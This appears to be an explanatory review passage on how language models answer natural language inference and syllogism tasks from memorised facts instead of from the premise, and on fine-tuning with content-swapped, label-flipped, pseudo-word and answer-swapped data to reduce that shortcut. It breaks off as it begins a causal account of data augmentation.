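# Fine-tuning language models on counterfactual data to reduce memorisation shortcuts

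## How models answer from memory instead of from the premise

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one statement, the premise, makes another statement, the hypothesis, true. If it does, the premise entails the hypothesis. For example, "Anna drove to Leeds" entails "Anna travelled to Leeds", because anyone who drives to a place travels to it. Entailment often holds in only one direction. "Anna travelled to Leeds" does not entail "Anna drove to Leeds", since she may have taken the train. Each statement has a predicate, which is the relation it asserts ("drove to", "travelled to"), and arguments, which are the noun phrases the predicate relates ("Anna", "Leeds"). Datasets store the correct answer for each pair as its label. Many datasets have three labels: entailment, contradiction, and neutral for hypotheses that the premise leaves open. Research on memory mostly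 merges the last two into "does not entail".

Replacing "Anna" and "Leeds" with "Napoleon" and "Tokyo" makes the statements in the example false but doesn't change the label. Language models, however, often answer "entails" because they recall that the hypothesis is true, and the premise has little influence on their answer. One proposed remedy is to fine-tune them on examples with swapped names, where recall no longer helps.

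Fine-tuning is further training of a model after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers give the model examples of a task with the correct answers and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers match. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added alongside them. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA at rank 8 (the rank sets the size of the added matrices) trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

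### Shortcuts from datasets and shortcuts from memory

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the usual test data and fails when the data change. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested several that NLI researchers had already documented. With word overlap, a model answers "entails" because the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, even when the premise is "the lawyer encouraged the actor" and the hypothesis is "the actor encouraged the lawyer". With negation, words like "not" and "never" push a model towards "contradiction". When the researchers added a truism such as "and green is not red" to each hypothesis, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%.

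The negation rule comes from quirks of datasets. Crowd workers who had to write a contradiction often added "not", so the word alone predicts the label. Shortcuts from pretraining memory can arise without such quirks. A model can say that "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube" simply because the second statement is a well-known fact. The two shortcuts therefore need different remedies. Replacing Google and YouTube with obscure names stops the model from relying on memorised facts about them, but leaves the "not" cue in place. Rewriting the hypotheses without telltale words removes that cue, but the model can still answer from memory.

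Current models still use dataset cues. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) built 368 new NLI items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, too recent for any of the eight language models tested to have seen. Some items imitated MNLI, a standard crowdsourced dataset, and others avoided its known cues. The researchers deleted all the nouns and measured how much of its above-chance performance each model kept. All eight kept more on the MNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the cue-free ones (37–57%). When the researchers deleted everything except nouns and verbs, which removes "not" and "never", the order reversed in all seven models tested this way. Most items had only one volunteer's label, and the cue-free hypotheses were longer, but noise is unlikely to explain such a regular pattern.

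In that study, "memorisation" means having seen the test item itself during pretraining, and the results are evidence against it. Counterfactual fine-tuning addresses a different problem, in which the model recalls a fact about the world that happens to make the hypothesis true.

### Attestation bias

The term "attestation bias" comes from McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*. It is a model's tendency to answer "entails" more often when the hypothesis is attested, whatever the premise says. A hypothesis is attested if the model calls it true when asked, without the premise, whether it is true, false or unknown. McKenna, Li and colleagues tested Meta's LLaMA-65B, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-540B. Their main dataset was the part of Levy/Holt in which entailment holds in one direction only. Each statement in Levy/Holt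 has one predicate and two arguments.

This hypothesis-only probe requires no training, unlike the older method of training a classifier on hypotheses to expose a dataset's quirks. But it records how the model labels the hypothesis, which does not establish that the statement appears in the training text.

On the original pairs, GPT-3.5 answered "entails" for 77.6% of attested hypotheses and 63.6% of the others. That gap alone proves little, because real entailments in a dataset may also tend to be about real facts. McKenna and colleagues therefore devised the random-premise test, which works as follows:

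1. Take a pair from the dataset, such as "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and "George Bush is a politician from Texas".
2. Keep the hypothesis and both arguments unchanged.
3. Replace the premise's predicate with one drawn at random from other premises, requiring only that it take arguments of the same types (here a person and a place). The premise might become "George Bush resided in Texas".
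4. Relabel the pair "does not entail", since two predicates paired at random rarely stand in that relation.
5. Put the pair to the model and count every "entails" as an error.

McKenna and colleagues checked the new pairs by hand and found that 86.6% were non-entailments, as labelled, 3.8% were undecidable and 9.6% happened to be true entailments. A flawless model would therefore still sometimes answer "entails".

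All three models wrongly answered "entails" about twice as often for attested hypotheses as for the rest. GPT-3.5 did so for 41.3% of attested hypotheses and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2; the ratios for LLaMA and PaLM were 1.9 and 2.0. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true only lowered its rates to 39.0% and 17.6%. LLaMA and PaLM had been pretrained but not instruction-trained, so the bias must already be present after pretraining.

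Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, turned the comparison into a single score:

AttBias = P(Entail | hypothesis attested) − P(Entail | hypothesis not attested)

Suppose a model receives 200 random-premise pairs and judges 80 of the hypotheses true when it sees them without a premise. It answers "entails" for 32 of those 80 (40%) and 18 of the other 120 (15%), so its AttBias is 25 percentage points. Some random premises will entail their hypotheses by accident, which raises both rates, but the effect largely cancels in the subtraction unless it is more common in one group. A model that answered "entails" to every pair would score zero, so a low score doesn't prove good inference and has to be read alongside accuracy.

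Cheng and colleagues measured four open models before any fine-tuning. Llama-3-70B scored 19.2, Llama-3-8B 23.1, a DeepSeek-R1 model distilled into Llama-8B 26.0, and Mistral-7B 33.0. These models date from 2023 to early 2025 and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, but they still had the problem that McKenna and colleagues first described in older models.

### Names as an index to memory

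If a model recalls a fact about George Bush and Texas, the names presumably prompt the recall. McKenna and colleagues tested this by replacing the arguments with typed placeholders ("location X exports tons of food Y"), rare real names, or common real names, while keeping both predicates and the label the same. The table gives recall, the percentage of true entailments that each model recognised.

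| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Rare names | Common names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 68.4 | 66.9 | 63.8 | 53.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.3 | 75.7 | 66.5 | 55.3 |
| PaLM-540B | 76.2 | 50.8 | 58.7 | 52.4 |

Precision, the percentage of "entails" answers that were correct, changed much less. The models had been using the names to recognise many entailments, even though the names are irrelevant to the logic.

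The oddness of the swapped sentences ("Helsinki exports Granny Smith") probably explains part of the drop in recall. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because rare names ought to look at least as odd as common ones, and all three models did better with the rare ones. McKenna and colleagues conclude that the more a model has read about an entity, the worse it handles a new inference about it. PaLM's result with placeholders fits this conclusion badly, because its recall fell by 25 points even though a model has no memories about a placeholder.

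Answering from memory hurts performance most clearly when memory and the correct label disagree. For example, "Google owns YouTube" does not entail "Google bought YouTube", although the second is a well-known fact. McKenna and colleagues scored the models separately on pairs where attestation predicts the correct label and pairs where it predicts the wrong one. They used AUC, the area under a curve that scores a classifier over all confidence thresholds, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 100. GPT-3.5 fell from 85.0 on the agreeing pairs to 10.8 on the disagreeing ones, LLaMA from 65.5 to 8.1, and PaLM from 79.1 to 31.5. Placeholders narrowed the gap for all three. To check the probe, the researchers replaced each model's own verdict on the hypothesis with a majority vote of the three. The gaps for LLaMA and PaLM grew slightly, while GPT-3.5's shrank from 74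 points to 47. A more limited test of GPT-4 showed the same pattern.

Attestation bias matters whenever a system has to answer from a document. McKenna and colleagues give the example of a model that answers staff questions from a company's HR rulebook. The rulebook passage is the premise, and a model with this bias may confirm something that is true of most companies but appears nowhere in this company's rules.

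They also found a second bias, based on word frequency. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones ("sprint" is rarer than "run"), and entailment usually goes from the specific to the general. A model can therefore do fairly well by answering "entails" whenever the hypothesis has the more common predicate. The researchers estimated frequencies from Google's counts of words in books and ran the random-premise test with placeholders instead of names, so that models could make almost no use of memories of particular people and places. The models were 1.6 to 2.0 times more likely to answer "entails" wrongly when the premise's predicate was the rarer one. The effect was weaker with real names. Models thus seem to rely more on word frequency when they can't use memory, so a model fine-tuned out of one bias might fall back on the other.

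### The content effect in syllogisms

Psychologists had described something similar in people long before. A syllogism is an inference from two premises to a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Whether the conclusion is actually true is a separate question, so there are four combinations. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, illustrate them with examples like these:

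| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers, and robins are birds, so robins have feathers. | All mammals walk, and whales are mammals, so whales walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen, and mice need oxygen, so mice are insects. |

The content effect is the change in accuracy on logical form caused by how believable the content is. Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard showed it in people in 1983. Their participants accepted invalid syllogisms about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. They also rejected some valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, though this tendency was weaker.

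Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave new problems of this kind to people and several models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. On syllogisms, both people and models were more accurate when belief and logic agreed, and their main error was to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions. On a much easier task, completing sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", the models nearly always chose the ending that followed from the premise, and any effect of belief on accuracy was too small to detect. Content therefore seems to interfere mostly when the logic is hard.

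In both the content effect and attestation bias, the truth of the conclusion influences a verdict that should depend only on whether the conclusion follows from the premises. In Levy/Holt, the model has to work out the meaning of two predicates, whereas in a syllogism it has to work out the form given by words like "all" and "some". SemEval-2026 Task 11 is a competition on the content effect with its own scoring formula, and *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes one entry.

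### How strong the effect is in newer models

Newer models show much less of the content effect when they reason in steps before answering. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) measured the effect on a scale from 0, where believability has no influence on the verdict, to 1, where it determines the verdict. Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 0.213 when it answered directly, recognising 97% of valid syllogisms with believable conclusions but only 61% of those with unbelievable ones. When it reasoned in steps, it scored 0.014.

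To find a cause, the same researchers computed two directions in a model's internal activity, one that separates "valid" from "invalid" verdicts and one that separates "true" from "false". The cosine similarity between them was 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical, compared with close to zero for unrelated concepts. Adding the "true" direction to a model's activity could flip its verdict on validity. So these models confuse truth with validity at least partly because they represent the two similarly.

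In December 2025, Poddar and colleagues tested a larger set of 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Accuracy was on average 10.8 points higher when logic and believability agreed than when they conflicted. The gap was less than 2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS-20B, but 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

The average gap may reflect more than belief bias, because the two sets contain different shares of invalid syllogisms. Half of the syllogisms use nonsense words, and Poddar and colleagues count their conclusions as unbelievable. Their published totals imply that 64 of the 82 "agreeing" items are invalid, against 20 of the 78 "conflicting" ones. A model that always answered "invalid" would score 78% on the agreeing set and 26% on the conflicting set, a gap of 52 points with no belief bias. Llama 3.2 3B accepted 16% of the valid syllogisms, so most of its gap may come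 from a habit of answering "invalid". Gemma 3 27B leaned towards "valid", accepting 93% of the valid syllogisms and more than half of the invalid ones, and had a gap of 13.7 points in the opposite direction. This problem doesn't affect the result for the best models, which were right at least 97% of the time on both sets.

However, short syllogisms with explicit rules are a favourable case, and models still have a great deal of memorised knowledge to draw on. In November 2026 Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, and removed the evidence passages that the questions were about. Six models kept 64–89% of their above-chance AUC. The wording of the questions revealed little about the answers, since a classifier trained on the questions alone did no better on the three most recent test sets than always choosing the more common answer. The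 models had most likely memorised the relevant biomedicine. Here memory led to correct answers, and the experiment did not include passages that contradict it. A good score on a test with evidence attached is therefore weak proof that a model has used the evidence.

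## How the training sets are built

To train a model out of answering from memory, developers need examples in which memory does not predict the correct label. They usually make these by editing ordinary examples. Some edits keep the label and others change it, and researchers call both kinds of data "counterfactual". The table shows each kind of edit applied to the same example.

| | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
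|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | Lincoln was assassinated in Washington | Lincoln died in Washington | entails |
| Content-swapped pair | Steve Jobs was assassinated in London | Steve Jobs died in London | entails |
| Label-flipping edit | Lincoln was inaugurated in Washington | Lincoln died in Washington | does not entail |

Content-swapped data replace the arguments but keep the predicates, logical form and label. In the Steve Jobs example, the hypothesis follows from the premise, but a model that answers from memory will tend to reject the swapped pair because Jobs did not die in London. A label-flipping edit is a small change that alters the correct label. In the Lincoln example, the edit changes only one word. Both statements are still true, but the hypothesis no longer follows from the premise.

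### Label-flipping edits

Label-flipping is the older and more common form of counterfactual augmentation, the practice of adding edited examples to a training set. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to write the edits. For NLI they drew 2,500 pairs from SNLI, a large crowdsourced dataset about everyday scenes. Workers rewrote one sentence of a pair and kept the other unchanged, producing a version for each of the two labels the pair did not already have. One premise describes an older man with glasses, and the hypothesis "The man has no glasses" contradicts it. Workers changed the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses" (entailment) and "The man wears bifocals" (neutral).

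After such edits, nearly the same words occur with all three labels, so a model can no longer infer the label from a particular word. The edits do little to reduce reliance on memorised facts, because SNLI's sentences mostly concern unnamed people about whom a model has no facts to recall. The method also depends on workers changing all the relevant features. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) treats an edit as a vector that moves an example from one label to the other. If workers change only some of the features, a model may learn to neglect the rest.

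### The reasoning behind content swapping

Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, give a medical example that explains the logic of a swap. A classifier reads doctors' notes from several hospitals and predicts the diagnosis. The hospitals differ in writing style and in how often they see the illness, so the classifier learns to use style as a clue and does worse at a new hospital. Its prediction ought to stay the same if the hospital changes and the diagnosis does not. Let X(z) be the note that a doctor at hospital z would have written for a given diagnosis, and let f be the classifier. The requirement is then:

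f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for any two hospitals z and z′

In NLI, the names correspond to the hospital and the label to the diagnosis. We can't observe the note the same patient would have received at another hospital, but we can write the NLI counterfactual by replacing Lincoln with Steve Jobs. Kaushik and colleagues describe an earlier use of this idea, in which researchers swapped gendered words ("the doctor ran because he is late" became "she is late") to balance the data a model learned word meanings from.

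Swapping the arguments is only safe if the label stays correct, so developers need to know which predicates entail which others regardless of their arguments.

### From news articles to typed predicates

Cheng and colleagues take this knowledge from an entailment graph, in which each node is a predicate and each arrow is a rule that one predicate entails another for given types of argument. The team builds the graph with the method from *Learning Typed Entailment Graphs with Global Soft Constraints* (Hosseini, Chambers and colleagues, 2018), which needs no human labels.

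The training sets are built from NewsSpike, a corpus of 550,000 news articles from early 2013. Its compilers sought out reports of the same story from different sources, and the method relies on this repetition. One newspaper might write that a gunman assassinated a politician in a city, and another that the politician died there.

A parser first breaks each sentence into predicates and pairs of arguments. For "Obama visited Hawaii in 2012" it produces three relations, between Obama and Hawaii, Obama and 2012, and Hawaii and 2012. The software reduces verbs to their base form and converts passives to actives, so that "Google bought YouTube" and "YouTube was bought by Google" count as the same relation.

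A second tool links each argument to an entry in Freebase, a public database of facts, so that "Obama" and "Barack Obama" count as one person. The entry also gives the argument one of 48 types, such as person, location or disease. Arguments the tool cannot link get the default type "thing". The output is a list of typed predicates, such as "(person) was assassinated in (location)", each with all the argument pairs that appeared with it.

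### The Weeds score

If one predicate entails another, the second should apply wherever the first does. Everyone who was assassinated in a city presumably died there, but most people who died in a city were not assassinated. Most argument pairs that occur with "was assassinated in" should therefore also occur with "died in", but not the reverse.

Weeds and Weir (2005), in *Co-occurrence Retrieval*, give formulas for this overlap, which they devised to compare words. Let F(p) be the set of argument pairs seen with predicate p, and let w(p, c) be the weight of pair c for that predicate. For a possible rule "p entails q":

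Precision = (sum of w(p, c) over the pairs in both F(p) and F(q)) ÷ (sum of w(p, c) over all pairs in F(p))

Recall = (sum of w(q, c) over the pairs in both F(p) and F(q)) ÷ (sum of w(q, c) over all pairs in F(q))

Weeds similarity = 2 × Precision × Recall ÷ (Precision + Recall)

Hosseini and colleagues use pointwise mutual information as the weight, which is the logarithm of how much more often a predicate and a pair occur together than they would by chance. A pair that occurs with every predicate therefore gets a low weight.

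Suppose all weights are 1 and the articles contain "was assassinated in" with four pairs: Lincoln and Washington, Kennedy and Dallas, Gandhi and Delhi, and Rabin and Tel Aviv. They contain "died in" with twelve pairs, including the first three but not Rabin and Tel Aviv, because no article happens to use those words about him. Precision is 3/4, or 0.75, and recall is 3/12, or 0.25. The Weeds similarity is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25), or 0.375.

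For the reverse rule, that "died in" entails "was assassinated in", precision and recall swap, so the similarity is again 0.375. A high score thus indicates that two predicates are related, but not which one entails the other. Hosseini and colleagues point out this symmetry and got their best results with Balanced Inclusion, the square root of the product of precision and a symmetric similarity. In the example, it gives about 0.53 for the correct direction and 0.31 for the wrong one.

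Cheng and colleagues say they score entailment with Weeds similarity and do not mention a separate test of direction. If they used only the symmetric formula, some of their positive examples may have the entailment reversed. There are probably few of these, since three of their four models improved clearly on a test containing only one-way entailments.

### Negatives, names and the prompt

Cheng and colleagues extract 5,500 positive examples in this way. They make 5,500 negatives by replacing a predicate with another that takes the same types of argument. A negative might pair the premise "(person) was assassinated in (location)" with the hypothesis "(person) was born in (location)" and the label "does not entail".

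Next, for each rule, a program picks random entities of the right types and uses them to fill the slots in both statements. The rule "was assassinated in entails died in", filled with Steve Jobs and London, yields the premise "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London" and the hypothesis "Steve Jobs died in London". Jobs was not assassinated and did not die in London, but the hypothesis still follows from the premise. The program picks names at random for both labels, so the names do not predict the answer.

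Finally, the program wraps each pair in a question of the form "If [premise], then [hypothesis]. Is that true or false?", with the options "True" and "False". The model learns to produce the correct option, followed by a short sentence stating whether the premise entails the hypothesis. Although "true" applies to the whole if-then statement, the model has to answer "True" to thousands of questions that contain a false claim about the world, and it goes through the set twelve times.

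Cheng and colleagues tested whether models were learning only the format. They kept the prompt unchanged but shuffled the predicates at random, which made the rules wrong. Models fine-tuned on the shuffled set scored close to chance on the two NLI datasets. The content of the rules clearly matters, so a training set with many wrong rules could seriously harm performance.

When Cheng and colleagues swapped names at random in their test data, only 0.89% of the new hypotheses were attested. If the training hypotheses are similar, the training set contains thousands of false-sounding hypotheses that follow from their premises but almost no true-sounding ones that don't, like the one about Lincoln's inauguration. Attestation bias leads models to accept the latter. The training reduced the bias on such pairs anyway, so some of what the models learned from false statements must carry over to true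 ones.

### Why types must match

"Runs" means "leads" in "runs a company" but "uses" in "runs software". A program that applied the rule "(person) runs (organisation) entails (person) leads (organisation)" and ignored the types could produce "Tim Cook runs Photoshop" and "Tim Cook leads Photoshop". It would wrongly label the pair "entails", and the model would learn from that label.

The program therefore needs types at two points. When it fills a rule, types keep each predicate in its original sense. When it scores the predicates, types keep the evidence separate, with one graph for people and companies and another for people and programs. Types offer hardly any protection when the linking tool fails to recognise something, because it then gets the default type "thing".

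### Where labels still go wrong

Many mined rules are wrong even when the types are right. Hosseini and colleagues examined 100 entailments that their best system had wrongly accepted, at a setting where 76% of its positive answers were correct. In 57, the two predicates merely tended to occur together. For example, Microsoft both released and developed Internet Explorer, but releasing a product doesn't entail developing it. Another 31 arose because the software removes words like "may" and "can", which turns a possibility into a fact. Parsing errors and a word-matching rule caused the remaining 12, such as "came to Texas" entailing "came from Texas".

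Sports results can produce such rules. Arsenal beat Manchester United on one date and lost to them on another, so the same pair of teams appears with both "beat" and "lost to", which suggests that winning entails losing. Guillou, Bijl De Vroe and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Temporal Information in Entailment Graph Mining*, deal with this by counting a shared pair only if the two events happened at about the same time. "Beat" then still overlaps with "played", but not with "lost to", because the win and the loss happened on different dates. Cheng and colleagues work from the same news corpus and describe no filter of this kind.

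A developer can reduce the noise by using only the highest-scoring rules, since a set of 5,500 positives needs very few of them. *Entailment Graph Learning with Textual Entailment and Soft Transitivity* (2022) reports 304,000 typed predicates from this corpus. That graph links only predicates that share an argument pair, so many true rules are missing. This is a much smaller problem for a training set than for a system that answers questions from the graph, where it is serious.

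Other rules hold for some arguments and fail for others. McKenna, Guillou and colleagues (2021), in *Multivalent Entailment Graphs for Question Answering*, observe that a person who writes a book is an author, while a person who writes software is a programmer. Types can separate these cases if they distinguish books from software, but they don't help when a rule holds for one thing and fails for another of the same type. For example, "was born in" nearly always entails "is a citizen of" for Canada but not for Switzerland, and both are locations. A training example made by filling a rule mined from Canadian news with Swiss places would be mislabelled.

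Even the rule about assassination has exceptions. James Garfield was shot in Washington but died in New Jersey eleven weeks later. NLI researchers usually accept such exceptions because they count a hypothesis as entailed if a typical reader would infer that it is very probably true.

Random negatives also contain errors. If accidental entailments are as common among them as in the random-premise test (9.6%), about 530 of the 5,500 are mislabelled. Cheng and colleagues inspected 50 pairs from each of two test sets with swapped names and found them all sound. The predicates and labels in those test sets come from human-annotated datasets, so the check supports the name swapping but does not test the mined rules.

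### Invented words in syllogisms

Developers can avoid label errors if the label follows from the form of the sentences. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi, 2024) starts from templates for syllogisms. Each premise has one of four forms ("all", "no", "some", "some are not"), which gives 16 combinations for two premises. The terms can be arranged in four orders, which makes 64 templates. In 27 of them at least one conclusion follows from the premises, and in the other 37 no conclusion follows.

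The researchers fill the templates with 4,000 pseudo-words, which look like words but have no meaning. For example, the premises might be "All zorps are flims" and "No blents are flims", from which it follows that no zorps are blents. The model chooses among nine options, listed in random order: the eight possible statements about zorps and blents, and "Nothing follows". Each pass through the data uses every template once, with new words each time. The researchers choose the best version of the model using another 1,000 pseudo-words that do not appear in training.

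When an example uses real names, as in the Steve Jobs example, the model must override what it has memorised, whereas pseudo-words give it nothing to recall. Fine-tuning on pseudo-word examples brought the larger of two models close to perfect accuracy on syllogisms with real words.

The approach doesn't work for entailments between predicates, because if a program replaced "was assassinated in" with an invented verb, nobody could tell what followed from it. Cheng and colleagues therefore randomise the nouns and have to accept the errors that come with mined verbs.

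### Arbitrary entities in Wikipedia text

Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2022) designed MERIt to train models on logical reasoning with unlabelled text, and they encountered the memory shortcut in a data set they had generated themselves. They pick two entities that appear in the same sentence of a Wikipedia article. That sentence becomes the correct option, and a chain of other sentences that connects the two entities through intermediate ones becomes the context. They make the wrong options by inserting the two entities into other sentences, which keeps the names but changes the relation between them.

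Training uses a contrastive loss:

loss = −log [ exp f(x, x⁺) ÷ Σ exp f(x, x′) ]

Here x is the context, x⁺ is the correct option, and f is the score the model gives to a context and an option. The sum runs over the correct option and the wrong ones. The loss falls as the correct option's score rises relative to the others.

The correct option is a real, true sentence from Wikipedia, while the wrong ones are artificial and usually false, so a model can pick the right one from general knowledge without reading the context. The researchers therefore replace some of the entities, in the context and in all the options, with arbitrary entities from other articles. In one of their examples, "Napoleon" becomes "Bihar", an Indian state, and "the Dutch" become "the Din". The correct option then has the Din contributing 17,300 soldiers to Bihar's armies, which is no more factual than the wrong options.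 A replacement need not be the same type of entity as the original, so the altered text has the state of Bihar appointing "his brother" to a kingdom.

The labels are less meaningful here than in the other data sets. In the Napoleon example, the context concerns the appointment of Napoleon's brother and a Dutch rebellion, neither of which implies anything about 17,300 soldiers. Jiao and colleagues assume only that the context and the option do not contradict each other. Some of the wrong options are also clumsily worded, such as one that has the emperor annexing "the Dutch to the Napoleon". Replacing entities doesn't fix the grammar, so awkward wording may still give some answers away.

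Entity replacement improved results on ReClor, a set of logic questions from graduate admission exams. The RoBERTa language model scored 55.6% before MERIt training, 57.9% after MERIt training without the replacement, and 59.6% after MERIt training with it. The replacement accounts for 1.7 of the 4 points gained. RoBERTa is much smaller than the language models of 2026, so this result is weak evidence of how much they would gain.

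### Swapped answers in reading passages

For questions answered from a document, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replace the answer inside the passage. One question asks whom the United States fought in the First World War, and the passage names Germany. They change every "Germany" in the passage to "Taiwan", which becomes the correct answer. In their notation, an example (q, a, c) of question, answer and passage becomes (q, a′, c′). The question stays the same, and the correct answer is still whatever the passage gives, so it changes to the swapped name.

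A program first finds the questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location, and discards the rest. It can then choose the substitute in four ways. For a question whose answer is Saint Peter, the researchers give these examples:

| Type of substitute | Example | Fluent | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original passage) | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |
| Another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
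| Same type, from the same dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Same type, with a chosen level of fame | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Different type | the United Nations | 16% | not measured |

The researchers graded 80 to 100 examples of each kind. "Fluent" is the share in which the substitute fitted the passage grammatically, and "correct" is the share in which a reader marked the substitute as the answer. Readers also missed the intended answer in 9% of the original passages, so swapping in an answer of the same type adds 4 to 9 percentage points of error. Substitutes of a different type are deliberately nonsensical, to test robustness.

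Broad entity types also allow absurd substitutes. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) cites a question about which team the Lions played at Thanksgiving, where the swap replaced the answer with "Heartbreak Hotel". When the researchers used more sensible substitutes, models gave the original, memorised answer more often, which was the opposite of what they had expected. This may be because an absurd name stands out as the thing to copy, which would make crude swaps easier to handle than a realistic conflict between a document and memory.

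Longpre and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on ordinary passages often ignored the swap and gave the old answer, in up to 20% of cases after training on one dataset and up to 75% after training on another. Adding swapped passages to the training data cut this to a negligible level. It also raised F1, a measure of how closely answers match the correct ones, by 4% to 7% on a dataset the model had not trained on. However, *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) reports that other researchers found such training does not easily generalise to conflicts created in other ways.

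### How the four methods compare

| Method | What it randomises | What it leaves untouched | Main source of wrong labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graphs | Both arguments, within their types | Predicates, and how common each one is | Wrong or backward rules, accidental entailments among the negatives | About 20 hours of ordinary computing, no annotators |
| Pseudo-words in syllogisms | All nouns | "All", "no", "some" and the sentence templates | None | Almost nothing |
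| Arbitrary entities (MERIt) | Some entities, without regard to type | The rest of the text, including clumsy wording | Options that are consistent with the context but don't follow from it | Automatic; training took 32 hours on four graphics cards |
| Swapped answers | The answer and every mention of it in the passage | The question and the rest of the passage | Misfits between the new name and the old text | Automatic, but needs a dataset of questions that people have written |

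Computing costs are modest in every case. Cheng and colleagues needed another 21 hours on four graphics cards to fine-tune their largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. Hand-written label-flipping edits cost more, but not prohibitively so. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 for each revision and $0.15 for each check, with three checks per pair, so 11,000 pairs would cost about $12,000. Each additional pair would add to that cost, whereas a program can refill an entailment graph with new names as often as needed.

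Models can learn new shortcuts from features that a method leaves unchanged. In an entailment graph, the predicates keep their frequencies. True rules tend to run from a rarer predicate to a more common one, but random negatives don't, so a model could score well on the training set by relying on predicate frequency. Adding reversed true rules as negatives would make that strategy fail, but Cheng and colleagues describe only negatives made by replacing predicates.

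The methods also differ in how a model's memory relates to the correct answer. In syllogisms with pseudo-words, the model has no relevant memory. In entailment-graph data, its memory almost always contradicts the hypothesis, whichever label is correct. In a swapped passage, the remembered answer is always wrong unless the substitute is another name for the same thing. Developers can mix in unedited examples to restore some cases where memory agrees with the text. Jiao and colleagues tried one, two and three swapped examples for every original, and accuracy on ReClor varied by less than one point.

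## The case for: entailment between everyday statements

Supporters of content-swapped data argue that if a program picks the names in each example without regard to the label, a model gains nothing by recalling whether the hypothesis is true. Answers from memory are then wrong as often as they are right, and each wrong answer during training adjusts the weights against relying on memory. Only the relation between the two predicates still predicts the label, so training can reward nothing else. Cheng and colleagues make this case for everyday statements, where a model has to know, for example, that a company owns another after buying it, but may also own one it never bought.

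### Label against memory

The table shows how a swap affects an imaginary set of 2,000 pairs, half of them entailments, assuming the model classifies half of the original hypotheses as attested.

| | Entails | Does not entail |
|---|---|---|
| Original names, hypothesis attested | 560 | 440 |
| Original names, hypothesis not attested | 440 | 560 |
| Swapped names, hypothesis attested | 9 | 9 |
| Swapped names, hypothesis not attested | 991 | 991 |

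A model that ignores the premise and answers "entails" whenever the hypothesis is attested gets 560 + 560 of the 2,000 pairs right (56%) with the original names. With swapped names it gets 9 + 991 right (50%), which is no better than chance.

These numbers are close to measured ones. The one-way part of Levy/Holt has 1,784 test pairs, half of them entailments. McKenna and colleagues found that attestation agreed with the label on 999 pairs for PaLM (56%), 955 for LLaMA (54%) and 947 for GPT-3.5 (53%). The nearly empty third row reflects the 0.89% of hypotheses that remained attested after Cheng and colleagues swapped the names in their test data.

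Memory is a weak guide to the label in Levy/Holt, even before a swap, because the dataset contains both directions of each one-way entailment. Most models have memorised both that Google bought YouTube and that Google owns it, so a model relying on memory answers "entails" in both directions and is right in only one. On RTE-1, an older NLI dataset with more varied sentences, agreement reached 60% for two of the three models.

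The independence argument is thus correct, but the swap removes only a small reward for using memory. In the imaginary set, the memory rule fails on 880 of the 2,000 original pairs and on 1,000 after the swap. The kind of failure changes much more. With the original names, the rule rejects 440 true entailments and accepts 440 false ones, while with swapped names it rejects 991 true entailments and accepts 9 false ones.

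### The causal account

Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, give the independence argument a mathematical form. Their example is again a classifier that reads doctors' notes, but the misleading clue is now the style of the person who wrote the note. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain staff, so style goes with diagnosis in the training data and may not do so elsewhere. Their model has four parts:

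- Y is the label. For the notes it is the diagnosis, and for NLI it is "entails" or "does not entail".
- C is an attribute that goes with the label in the training data by accident. For the notes it is the writer, and for NLI it is the names, along with whatever a model remembers about them.
- X is the whole text.
- X* is the part of the text that holds all its information about Y and that C does not affect. For NLI it is the two predicates and the types of their arguments.

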